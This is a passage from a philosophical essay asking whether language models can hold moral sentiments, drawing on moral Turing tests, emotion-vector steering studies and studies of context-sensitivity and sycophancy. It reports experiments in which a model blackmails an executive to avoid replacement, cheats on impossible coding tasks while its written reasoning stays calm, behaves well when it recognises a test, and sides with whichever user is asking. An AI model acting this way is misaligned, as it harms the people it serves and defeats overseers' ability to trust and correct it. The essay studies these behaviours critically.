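One reply is that we treat these appearances as evidence of feelings. If we learned that the colleague had rehearsed her apology to win a bet, we would probably withdraw our forgiveness, however convincing she had been. We also know that she is built much as we are, which supports inferring her feelings from her behaviour, as Hume's remarks on animals suggest. When a designer has made a robot look sorry, the designer's plan already explains the look, so we don't need to suppose that the robot feels sorry.

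A robot can also appear to have an emotion without having the dispositions that usually go with it. It might hang its head after knocking someone over, then knock someone over again a minute later. Coeckelbergh's argument is more persuasive if we imagine a robot whose conduct matches its expressions for years. People might then praise and blame it much as they do one another, and it would be hard to say what practical difference its lack of feeling made, but this would not make it a moral judge.

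### Moral Turing Tests

In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if a judge who questions it in writing can't tell it from a human. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a Moral Turing Test, which restricts the conversation to morality. They hoped to avoid disputes about ethical theory, since people who disagree about what is right can still recognise one another as moral agents.

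A machine could fail this test if the judge identified it because its answers were better than a person's. Allen and colleagues therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge decides whose responses are more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions, though without any conversation. They asked 68 university students why ten acts were or were not wrong, and selected the best answer for each. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They then paired each answer with one from GPT-4 and showed the pairs to 286 American adults, who did not know that a machine had written any of the answers.

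The participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the student's, but not significantly more compassionate. The difference was modest. On a scale from −10 (always chose GPT-4) to +10 (always chose the student), the median score for overall quality was −1.4, so a typical participant favoured GPT-4 in one or two more pairs than they favoured the student.

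GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one. After learning that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of the participants correctly identified the computer's answer more than half the time. Many said they recognized it by its word choice or length.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist column in the New York Times. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but not significantly more nuanced.

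In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's, using 20 of his columns from after the model's release. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a guide to style. The raters included business students and a small panel of academics and clergy. People who rated single pieces of advice found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. People who saw both and had to choose preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to establish a preference.

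In a second study with 642 participants, people favoured a human adviser in 72.6% of choices when they had not seen any advice, 53.2% when they could read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled, and 46.3% when they could read both without labels.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar conflict between which justifications people preferred and who they believed had written them. The 230 participants read justifications by people and by two models of the GPT-3.5 family, which were already old when the study appeared. Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the more advanced one, partly because the latter often repeated the word "appropriate" from the question. In dilemmas like pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the models than with the humans. But they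 agreed less with a justification when they believed a machine had written it.

### What a high rating measures

These ratings measure how readers respond to short pieces of writing. A speechwriter may condemn a crime more movingly than its victim could, but that doesn't show that the speechwriter disapproves of it more.

Style probably explains some of the preference. GPT-4's answers in the first study averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the machine's advantage to its language. When Garcia and colleagues had one model's answers rewritten to be shorter and include typos, people found them harder to identify as machine-written and no longer tended to favour the machine's answers in footbridge-type dilemmas. However, length and typos did not predict agreement by themselves.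 Meincke and colleagues matched the style more closely, and GPT-4 still did slightly better than Appiah.

Dilemmas this hard also have no established correct answers. Scientific American reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about the comparisons with Appiah because the questions Appiah's readers send him are so difficult. Researchers therefore have to use raters' approval as a substitute for correctness. But developers train chatbots on people's preferences between replies, so a high rating partly shows that this training worked.

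The studies are therefore good evidence that a machine can write moral advice that people find helpful. But nobody checked whether the machine's verdicts affected anything else it did, so the studies are poor evidence that it disapproves of anything.

### The right answers by the wrong process

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that could pass any test based on typed conversation. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that could be typed in, say, an hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. Block thought this machine would have the intelligence of a toaster.

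Nobody could build Block's machine, because if the judge had 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, there would be 1,000^10, or 10^30, different sequences of remarks after only ten turns. But Block needed only to show that producing the right outputs doesn't guarantee that a machine uses the right process.

A moral version of the table would produce criticism of John, answers to his excuses, and milder replies once it received the information that he was ill. The programmers would have done all the moral thinking when they wrote the entries.

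The table is a problem for the dispositional proposal because it too is disposed to give sensible answers, even to questions that nobody will ever ask. If disapproval were only a disposition to type certain sentences, the table would disapprove of John. A functionalist can deny that it does, because it contains no single state that arises from learning about the refusal and then has many effects. Each entry produces one line of text, and we could delete any entry without changing the others.

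Language models are not lookup tables of this kind. They are far too small to store every conversation, and they can answer questions nobody has asked before. But they learned from human writing, so we already have an explanation of why their moral remarks resemble ours.

Behaviour is weaker evidence of disapproval when a machine has been trained to imitate it. Suppose, for illustration, that a creature that disapproves of cheats shuns them in 90% of cases, and one that doesn't disapprove shuns them in 10%. If we start with even odds and see the creature shun a cheat, the probability that it disapproves rises from 50% to 90%. A machine trained to copy disapproving people might shun cheats in 85% of cases even without disapproving. If the other figures stay the same, seeing it shun a cheat raises the probability from 50% to only about 51%.

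When a machine is trained on human text, its resemblance to a disapproving person is weak evidence that it disapproves. But the training doesn't turn the resemblance into evidence against disapproval, because a machine might learn to predict what angry people write by developing a state that works somewhat like anger.

### The facsimile problem

A model's answers may look like the product of moral reasoning when the model is only reproducing a pattern from its training data. Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, call this the facsimile problem in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that their proposals are based on a distinction between moral performance and moral competence. Performance means giving appropriate answers, while competence means giving them because of the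 morally relevant considerations.

Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on new questions, since models have already encountered the standard dilemmas and much commentary on them. The questions should also be designed so that an answer that merely sounds right would be wrong. In one of their examples, artificial insemination makes a father the half-brother of his own child. The case resembles incest, but nobody commits incest, so a model that relied on the resemblance might condemn it for the wrong reason.

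They would also vary each question in ways that matter morally and in ways that don't. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. In Moving House, a competent model would respond to changes in whether Paul carried the television or whether John is ill, but ignore a change in the colour of the sofa. It should also give the same answer whichever format the question takes. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a brief reply.

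Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that the scenarios in existing tests often highlight the morally important features in advance, so a model doesn't have to notice them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue that tests give too much weight to verdicts and should assess the quality of the reasoning. However, a model can learn to imitate both verdicts and written reasoning.

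May did not think the AI systems of April 2026 had moral competence, but he thought future ones might. A machine that passed all these tests would have a much better claim to understand what makes John's refusal wrong. A sentimentalist would still want to know whether the machine was against the refusal, since a clever con artist could pass the same tests.

### A record is not a disposition

Behavioural tests record what a machine did in a finite number of cases, whereas a disposition also covers cases that never arise. A machine that criticised exploitative friends in 1,000 tests may be disposed to criticise them generally, or only when it detects that it is being tested.

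If a machine passes 1,000 test cases without a failure, and those cases are a random sample of the situations it will face, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. But researchers can rarely sample in this way, and the dispositional proposal requires disapproval to persist in unusual cases, such as those where the machine would gain by siding with John.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. One of their tests gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. The final version of the model was so likely to recognise the scenario as a test that it never blackmailed anyone, and they had to use an earlier version. The final version's clean record would have been weak evidence of what it would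 do if it took the situation to be real.

The researchers also looked for states inside the model and changed them, which doesn't depend on waiting for the right situation to occur.

### Finding 171 emotion concepts

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "desperate", "guilty", "indignant" and "resentful". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word or a direct synonym. They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its internal activity, which takes the form of long lists of numbers. For each emotion, they calculated:

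emotion vector = average activity in that emotion's stories − average activity across all the emotions

They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. The result is a direction in the space of the model's possible activity. As the model processes a word, researchers can measure how active a concept such as anger is by checking how far the model's activity points in this direction.

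The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking a painkiller and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active just before the model's reply, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The vectors differed from one another mainly along the two dimensions that psychologists often use for human emotions, how pleasant and how intense they are. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the model learned from human writing.

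### Changing the state to see what it does

A vector might be active during a behaviour without contributing to it. To test whether it contributes, the researchers used a method called steering, in which they added some of the vector to the model's activity, or subtracted some, and observed how the behaviour changed. They expressed the steering strength as a fraction of the normal size of the activity.

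The researchers first tested the model's preferences by having it choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64. They turned its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points would mean that an activity previously chosen half the time was chosen about 77% of the time.

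In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In a second test, the model has to write code that meets impossible requirements, and it can either cheat or admit that it can't meet them.

| Test | Steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | None | 22% |
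| Blackmail | "Desperate" up by 0.05 | 72% |
| Blackmail | "Calm" down by 0.05 | 66% |
| Blackmail | "Desperate" down or "calm" up by 0.05 | 0% |
| Cheating at code | "Desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 | Rises from about 5% to about 70% |
| Cheating at code | "Calm" from −0.1 to +0.1 | Falls from about 65% to about 10% |

These effects are large, and even their details are somewhat plausible psychologically. A little extra anger made blackmail more common, but with a lot of extra anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

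When the researchers increased desperation in the coding test, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. A state can therefore influence a model's behaviour without showing in its writing, which makes it harder to judge a model by its stated reasons.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions, meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of emotional humans and produced partly by internal representations of emotion concepts. They stress that this does not imply the model feels anything, and that their work neither settles that question nor depends on the answer. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, compares the model to a method actor, whose ideas about a character's emotions affect the performance.

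### Are functional emotions sentiments?

On a role-based view, a state is a sentiment if it has the right causes and effects. The study offers better evidence of such a state than a record of behaviour could. Qu objected that defining a desire as whatever moves us explains nothing. But the researchers identified the "desperate" vector from stories, without reference to blackmail or cheating, and only then found that it made both more likely. The vector is also a single state with many effects, and Block's table has no such state.

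One reason to hesitate is that the vectors represent emotions wherever those emotions occur. The same "angry" vector is active when the model reads about a furious customer, writes a furious character, or replies angrily itself. A novelist can use the concept of jealousy to decide what a character does next without being jealous.

Hume's theory suggests an answer. For him, the idea of anger and anger itself have the same parts and differ in force, so he would not be surprised to find one pattern doing both jobs. What matters is whether the pattern takes control of the agent's own conduct. In the model it sometimes does, since the assistant is the character whose words and actions reach the rest of the world. (Hume's difference in force is a felt one, so he could not accept this answer as it stands.)

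The second is that the vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who gets bad news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers looked for a lasting record of each speaker's emotional state and did not find a convincing one. They point out that the model can look back at earlier text, so it may not have to keep an emotion constantly active.

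This seems less of a problem for sentiments than for moods, since Prinz defines a sentiment as a disposition to have emotions. If the "angry" vector reliably activates when a request involves exploiting people, the model has a standing disposition even though no state persists between requests. Its attitude to a particular person, such as John, may be less durable, because without memory it would end with the conversation.

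I think a functionalist should accept that some of these states are at least simple relatives of sentiments, but someone who thinks sentiments must be felt has no reason here to change their mind.

### What would make them moral

Desperation is not a moral sentiment, and in these experiments it made the model behave worse. The study's closest example of moral disapproval is the model's response to a request to increase spending by young people on low incomes in a game with gambling-like features. The "angry" vector was active while the model reasoned about the harm to vulnerable users, and became less active once the model had refused. The vector was also active in training when the model refused to help design features that would exploit children.

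In these cases the state has something like the right cause. But the researchers did not report whether reducing the anger would have made the model more willing to help, so we don't know whether the anger contributed to the refusals. The model may have refused because of a learned rule, with anger only accompanying the refusal, like the anxiety of Prinz's smoker. Anthropic's later training also made the model less inclined to choose harmful tasks, but we would expect this whether training can instil disapproval or only rules.

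A moral sentiment would also need some correction for partiality. Steering towards "loving" made the model more likely to flatter users and accept their mistakes. When one user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the model was normally politely sceptical, but steering it towards "loving" made it encourage the belief. This is like the warmth that leads John's friend to excuse him.

Researchers could test for this with existing methods. They could measure the "indignant" and "resentful" vectors while the model considered John's refusal, and check whether the activity depended on what Paul had done for John, disappeared if John was ill, and stayed the same whoever was asking. Then they could suppress those vectors. If the model stopped criticising John and became willing to help him exploit other friends, but could still predict that most people would condemn him, they would have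 separated the model's own disapproval from its knowledge of what people disapprove of.

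## Why context makes moral responses hard to model

If disapproval of John is a disposition, we have to specify what triggers it. The trigger might be refusing to help a person who has helped you, but the disapproval should disappear if John is ill, or if the furniture Paul wants to move is stolen. These exceptions would need exceptions of their own, since John might be ill only because he drank all night to get out of the move. Some philosophers think nobody could finish such a list, and others have used this idea to argue that machines can't make moral judgements.

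### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that moral thought doesn't depend on general principles. His main premise is that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason in another, or even a reason against it.

One of Dancy's examples concerns belief. If something looks red, that is usually a reason to think it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to think it is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I discover that you stole it from the library, Dancy holds that I have no reason at all to return it to you, not just a weaker reason than I have to return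 it to the library.

Friendship can also be a reason for getting involved in one situation and against it in another. If Paul is John's friend, John has a reason to help him move. But if John sits on a panel choosing between Paul and a stranger for a job, the same friendship is a reason for John to step aside.

Context makes moral judgement harder to write down as a rule. Suppose a case has 20 features, each either present or absent. If every feature always counted the same way, a programmer could judge every case using 20 fixed weights. If any feature can change what the others contribute, the programmer may have to consider all 2^20 combinations separately, which is a little over a million.

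Dancy's critics reply that he leaves out part of the reasons he describes. Perhaps my reason to return the book is that I borrowed it from someone entitled to have it, and that always counts in favour of returning it. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that principles can also state when a feature counts. A principle might treat pleasure as a reason for an act unless it is pleasure in someone else's pain. This seems right, so Dancy's examples count only against simple principles. But a true principle might still be far too long for anyone to write.

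### Going on in the same way

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell describes a kind person as someone who reliably notices when another person's feelings are at stake and when that is what matters most. He compares this sensitivity to perception and denies that anyone could codify it. If we wrote down her outlook as a set of rules and applied them mechanically, the rules would sooner or later give an answer that seemed wrong even to her, although she hadn't changed her mind.

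McDowell supports this with Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. A pupil who has learned to add 2 might reach 1,000 and continue with 1,004 and 1,008, believing he is doing the same thing as before. The examples he has seen don't rule this out. People agree about how to continue because they share a training and a sense of what counts as similar. McDowell thinks that if even arithmetic depends on this, we shouldn't be suspicious of ethics for depending on it.

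In a 1981 paper, McDowell argued that an outsider with no grasp of a community's concerns might be unable to apply its moral words to new cases. The acts that people call cruel may have nothing in common that someone could recognise without understanding why cruelty matters. He raised this as a problem for theories that split a moral word's meaning into a neutral description and an attitude. Simon Blackburn replied that the things we find funny may also have nothing in common except that we find them funny, yet amusement is still a reaction.

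Blackburn's reply lets sentimentalists accept that moral responses can't be codified. It also helps the dispositional proposal. Nobody can list in advance everything that will make a particular person laugh, but she still has a sense of humour. Similarly, a machine could have a disposition to disapprove even if nobody could list its triggers. We would just have to identify the disposition by examples and tests instead of by a definition.

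### The argument against machines, and the reply from learning

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied uncodifiability to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argued that killing in war requires moral judgement, that moral judgement can't be reduced to a list of rules, and that a machine can only follow such a list. Because they recognised that this argument depends on what machines turn out to be able to do, they added a second, that even a machine that always chose correctly would not act for the right reasons. They compared such a machine to a racist soldier who fights in a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity.

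The first argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "rule". Every computer follows rules in the sense that it carries out instructions. But a neural network's instructions are to multiply numbers and pass on the results, and none of them refers to favours or promises. McDowell denied that we can codify which acts are right in terms that someone without moral sensitivity could apply. The laws of physics presumably govern our brains, but nobody thinks those laws codify ethics.

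Systems that learn from examples don't need a codified morality. In 2006, Marcello Guarini trained small neural networks to classify cases of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable, using examples but no stated principles. The networks classified many new cases correctly. Guarini was still cautious about particularism, because he thought revising one's verdicts after comparing cases might require something like principles. Language models now give verdicts on a much wider range of new cases.

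Joris Graff's *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2024) draws on McDowell, David Wiggins, Stuart Hampshire and Martha Nussbaum to describe moral sensitivity as an uncodified practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter and how they matter. On this account, machines with programmed rules are too rigid to have it. Machines that learn from examples face the problem of Wittgenstein's pupil, because any set of examples is compatible with many ways of continuing. Humans mostly continue in the same way because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes their needs, upbringing and everyday practices. A machine is outside this form of life, so it may draw lessons from the examples that no human would.

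Suppose a machine learns from a thousand stories about ungrateful friends, all told by the victim. It could learn to condemn ingratitude or to side with whoever is telling the story. Both rules fit the stories perfectly, and they lead to different judgments only when the ungrateful friend tells the story. Delphi's approval of genocide that made everybody happy looks like the result of a wrong rule that fit its training examples.

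Graff concludes that machines are unlikely to have full moral competence, though they might manage in limited areas of public morality that require less sensitivity. Graff shows that there is a risk, but not how large it is. Human writing contains much of our form of life, and a model trained on it might learn to go on as we do. Researchers can test this by changing the context of a moral question and seeing how the model's answer changes.

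### Which changes should matter

A judgement is sensitive to context if it changes with the circumstances or the wording. The sensitivity is warranted if what changed in the context bears on whether the act was wrong, and unwarranted otherwise. A machine whose verdicts never changed would have no unwarranted sensitivity, but it would also lack the warranted kind, so it would condemn John even if being in hospital excused him.

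Hume's general point of view, from which we set aside our own interests and attachments, gives some help in sorting the changes.

| Change to Moving House | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|
| Paul never carried the television | Yes, since John no longer owes him a favour |
| John has a fever | Yes, since he has an excuse |
| John asks for the verdict instead of Paul | No, if the facts are the same |
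| The judge is John's sister | No |
| The possible answers are "A" and "B" instead of "1" and "2" | No |
| John and Paul are brothers | Arguably, since brothers may owe each other more |

John's family ties appear in two rows with different answers. Hume's standpoint corrects for the judge's closeness to the people she is judging, so John's sister should reach the same verdict as anybody else. But closeness between the people in the story is one of the facts of the case. Hume accepted this in the *Treatise*, where he wrote that a man naturally loves his children more than his nephews, and his nephews more than his cousins, and that our ideas of duty follow the same order. An impartial judge can therefore approve of a father who looks after his children first.

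Moral responses are especially hard to model when the person judging is also the one who has to act. If a gang has kidnapped my family, my love for them gives me special duties, but it is also likely to bias me about what I may do to save them. I can check for this bias by asking whether I would allow a stranger to do the same for his family. If I wouldn't, my verdict probably reflects partiality rather than a belief about what families owe each other.

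### Twenty-two models and 302 dilemmas

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how LLMs' moral judgments change when the context of a dilemma changes. They started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection and selected those in which exactly one of the two options breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not deceive". GPT-4o then wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, and the researchers checked these variations. The final set had 302 base dilemmas.

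In one dilemma, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The variations work like this:

- Consequentialist (269 dilemmas): the text adds that killing the leader could prevent further crimes and innocent deaths.
- Emotional (138 dilemmas): the text adds the hostages' terrified screams on a recording.
- Relational (178 dilemmas): the hostages are now "your family".

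The 22 models came from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, with two further versions of Mistral's model by other developers. They ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered every version 60 times, in three question formats, with the two options in both orders. The share of answers that chose to break the rule gives a probability, P, and the measure of sensitivity is the change in P:

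contextual preference shift = P(break the rule, in the variation) − P(break the rule, in the base case)

Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 12 of 60 answers when the hostages are strangers and in 18 of 60 when they are family. P rises from 0.20 to 0.30, a shift of 0.10. The model still refuses to kill in most answers, so a shift of this size needn't reverse the verdict.

In the base dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models mostly kept to the rule. Nearly all of them became more willing to break it in the variations, and most shifts were between 0.05 and 0.15. On average, the consequentialist variations had the largest effect and the relational ones the smallest, but models differed: Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, responded more to emotion and closeness than to consequences. Models that followed the rules strictly in the base cases shifted about as much as the more permissive ones.

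Sauter and Schirmer switched off step-by-step reasoning to make the models comparable. When they switched it on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, five of the six shifts changed by less than 0.015. The sixth, Qwen3-8B's shift under the consequentialist variation, fell from 0.175 to 0.116.

These results show that the models are sensitive to context, but not that the sensitivity is warranted. A further benefit of killing the leader is plausibly a reason to do it. The screams are less clearly a reason, because anyone would expect hostages to be terrified. Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes as a control. The consequentialist and emotional variations add roughly ten words to a dilemma, while the relational ones add one or two, so the extra text might explain part of the difference in their effects.

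The variations also all favour breaking the rule, so a model that generally tends to choose whichever option a prompt emphasises would produce positive shifts too. Dancy's examples suggest a better test, one that includes cases where the same feature should count the other way, such as a judge whose own brother is on trial.

Their attempt to control the sensitivity by steering Llama 3.1 8B has a similar limitation. Their vector was the average difference between the model's activity on the variations and on the base cases, with more weight on dilemmas where the context had made rule-breaking more likely. Adding the vector made the shifts larger, and subtracting it made them smaller or even negative. Steering lowered the model's scores on tests of other abilities by one to three percentage points. A developer could use this method to make a legal assistant less responsive to family ties, for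 example. But it only adjusts how strongly closeness favours breaking a rule, and a morally sensitive judge also has to know when closeness should count against breaking it.

### How people's judgements shifted

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Each participant saw only one version of each dilemma and was told to answer intuitively. People also shifted towards breaking the rule, but closeness had the largest effect on them. The table compares their shifts with those of two models. The comparison is rough because the models' figures come from the full set of dilemmas.

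| Variation | People | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.061 |
| Emotional | 0.105 | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| Consequentialist | 0.083 | 0.053 | 0.175 |

The human ranking is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the relational shift (0.05 to 0.19) and the consequentialist shift (0.04 to 0.13) overlap heavily. Most participants were European and under 35, and the instruction to go with their gut feeling may have favoured emotion and closeness over consequences.

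Some individual cases reveal more than the averages. In a dilemma where soldiers had orders to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three variations changed people's answers a great deal but hardly affected the models'. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training to follow instructions makes models treat an order in a story as binding. By contrast, in a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, spelling out the harm shifted people's answers moderately but completely reversed those of some models.

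The study found that a model's agreement with people on the base dilemmas did not predict how closely its responses to context matched theirs. GPT-4o mini had the highest agreement, at 65%. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model built on Mistral 7B, had only 35%, but its shifts followed people's more closely than GPT-4o mini's did for two of the three variations. For emotional changes, the correlation between its shifts and people's was 0.61, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o mini and 0.11 for GPT-5.1.

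A model can match people's responses to a case without matching how those responses shift when the context changes. Suppose 45% of people would smuggle medicine for a stranger and 75% would do it for their own child. A model with a 45% chance of smuggling in both cases matches people exactly on the base case of the stranger, but closeness has no effect on its response. Another model goes from 10% to 40%. It is much stricter than people are, but closeness raises its chance of smuggling by the same 30 percentage points. A model that matched people on every possible case would also match their shifts, but agreement on a sample of base cases doesn't establish that it would match them on the other cases.

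Training can also change how closely a model tracks people's emotional shifts without much changing how often it agrees with them on the base cases. OpenHermes, Zephyr and Mistral's own 7B chat model all started from the same underlying model, and each agreed with people on 35% to 40% of the base cases. The correlation with people's emotional shifts was 0.61 for OpenHermes, 0.22 for Zephyr and about zero for Mistral's chat model.

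We shouldn't read too much into any single correlation, though. With 132 participants and four versions, only about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, so chance alone could easily move the human shift in one dilemma by 0.12. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only six of the study's 66 correlations do. The survey shows that base agreement does not guarantee similar sensitivity, but it is too small to rule out a moderate connection.

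### Emotions that don't belong to the case

The emotional variations involved the victims' feelings. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) changed the narrator's feelings instead. They took everyday situations, such as buying a puppy from a breeder rather than adopting one from a shelter, and had the narrator act with joy or remorse. Seven models rated how acceptable each act was, from 1 to 7.

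Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The effect was largest in Qwen3-8B, at +1.21 and −1.15 points. GPT-5.1's ratings changed by only +0.12 and −0.24.

They then used sets of four claims about what someone deserves. In one set, the narrator expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, because it is her birthday, because his brother has died, or because she cheated on him. Only the first two are reasonable. The researchers counted how often adding an emotion led a model to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones.

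| Model | Reversals with a positive emotion | Reversals with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4% | 3% |

The headline figure of 20% therefore comes from one small model. The rates of 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash are low enough that ordinary variation in the ratings could explain some of them.

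These reversals are fairly clear examples of unwarranted sensitivity, because the narrator's mood doesn't affect whether an anniversary is a good reason to expect dinner. The everyday situations are harder to classify. Remorse usually made an act more acceptable to the models, and relief often made it less so. If Hume is right that we judge acts as signs of character, remorse is relevant, because someone who regrets hurting a friend seems less callous than someone who enjoys it.

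Saim and Jiang had four people rate 100 of the situations. Their average rating was 3.82 without an emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one, so as a group they didn't share the models' general pattern. But one of the four did show it, and four raters are too few to show what people in general would do.

### Labels and the order of options

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements depended on how the options were labelled, which they should not. In their scenarios, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the model must choose which of two groups will die. Kazuhiro Takemoto had earlier used such choices to work out whether models prefer to save the young, the law-abiding, or the larger group.

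When Oh and Demberg repeated this with Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, they got nearly the same preferences. Then they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and the preferences almost entirely reversed. With the new labels, the model nearly always either chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

A preference for a label can look like a moral preference when the test assigns groups to labels unevenly. If Case 1 more often spares the elderly, a model that tends to answer "Case 1" regardless of the scenario will seem to value old people's lives. Oh and Demberg found this kind of imbalance in the original scenarios. When they corrected it, some models chose more or less randomly on several of the supposed values.

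This is why Sauter and Schirmer presented the options in both orders and in several formats, then averaged the results. Averaging removes the bias from the total, but it can hide how the model chooses. A model that always picks the first option gets a probability of 0.5, the same as one that weighs both options equally.

### Siding with whoever asks

The general point of view requires, above all, that a verdict not depend on whose side the judge is on. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ELEPHANT* using posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. They collected 1,591 posts in which readers had cleared the poster, then used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other party's side. A model with a consistent view should clear one narrator and blame the other.

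The 11 models tested, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, cleared both narrators in 48% of the conflicts. In Moving House, this would mean telling Paul that he is right to be angry and telling John that he did nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues also found that the human preference data developers use in training tends to reward agreeing with the user in this way. So training tends to push a machine to side with John whenever he is asking, and its disapproval would have to persist despite that.

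The 48% figure may overstate the models' inconsistency. The models could answer only that the narrator was or wasn't at fault, so a model that found neither person at fault would clear both narrators. Retelling a story can also change it. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner. The mother's version calls the outing a "much-needed" night with colleagues, which gives her an excuse that the original lacked, so a judge could reasonably be more lenient.

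Newer models still have the problem. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (November 2026), Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,000 of these pairs, both through each model's public website and through the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface but in 43.0% on the website. ChatGPT cleared both narrators more often on its website, by 24.2 percentage points.

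These differences are much too large to be noise, since repeated attempts on the websites gave the same result 91.4% of the time. Klem and Peters could not determine the cause, but companies often add hidden instructions and other features to their websites. This makes it hard to identify a model's dispositions, as with the fragile glass in its packing material, except that with a chatbot we may not even know which behaviour comes from the model and which from the additions. It is safest to attribute the disposition to the whole system that people use.

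Reasoning before answering may reduce this side-taking. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found less of it in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons this way. The evidence is weak because the study was a five-week course project.

### Noticing what matters

In all these experiments, the researchers made the important features obvious. Moral sensitivity in Graff's sense includes noticing those features, which is harder when a story also contains irrelevant details such as the weather or the traffic. Snoswell and colleagues found the same weakness in the great majority of the 69 papers they surveyed.

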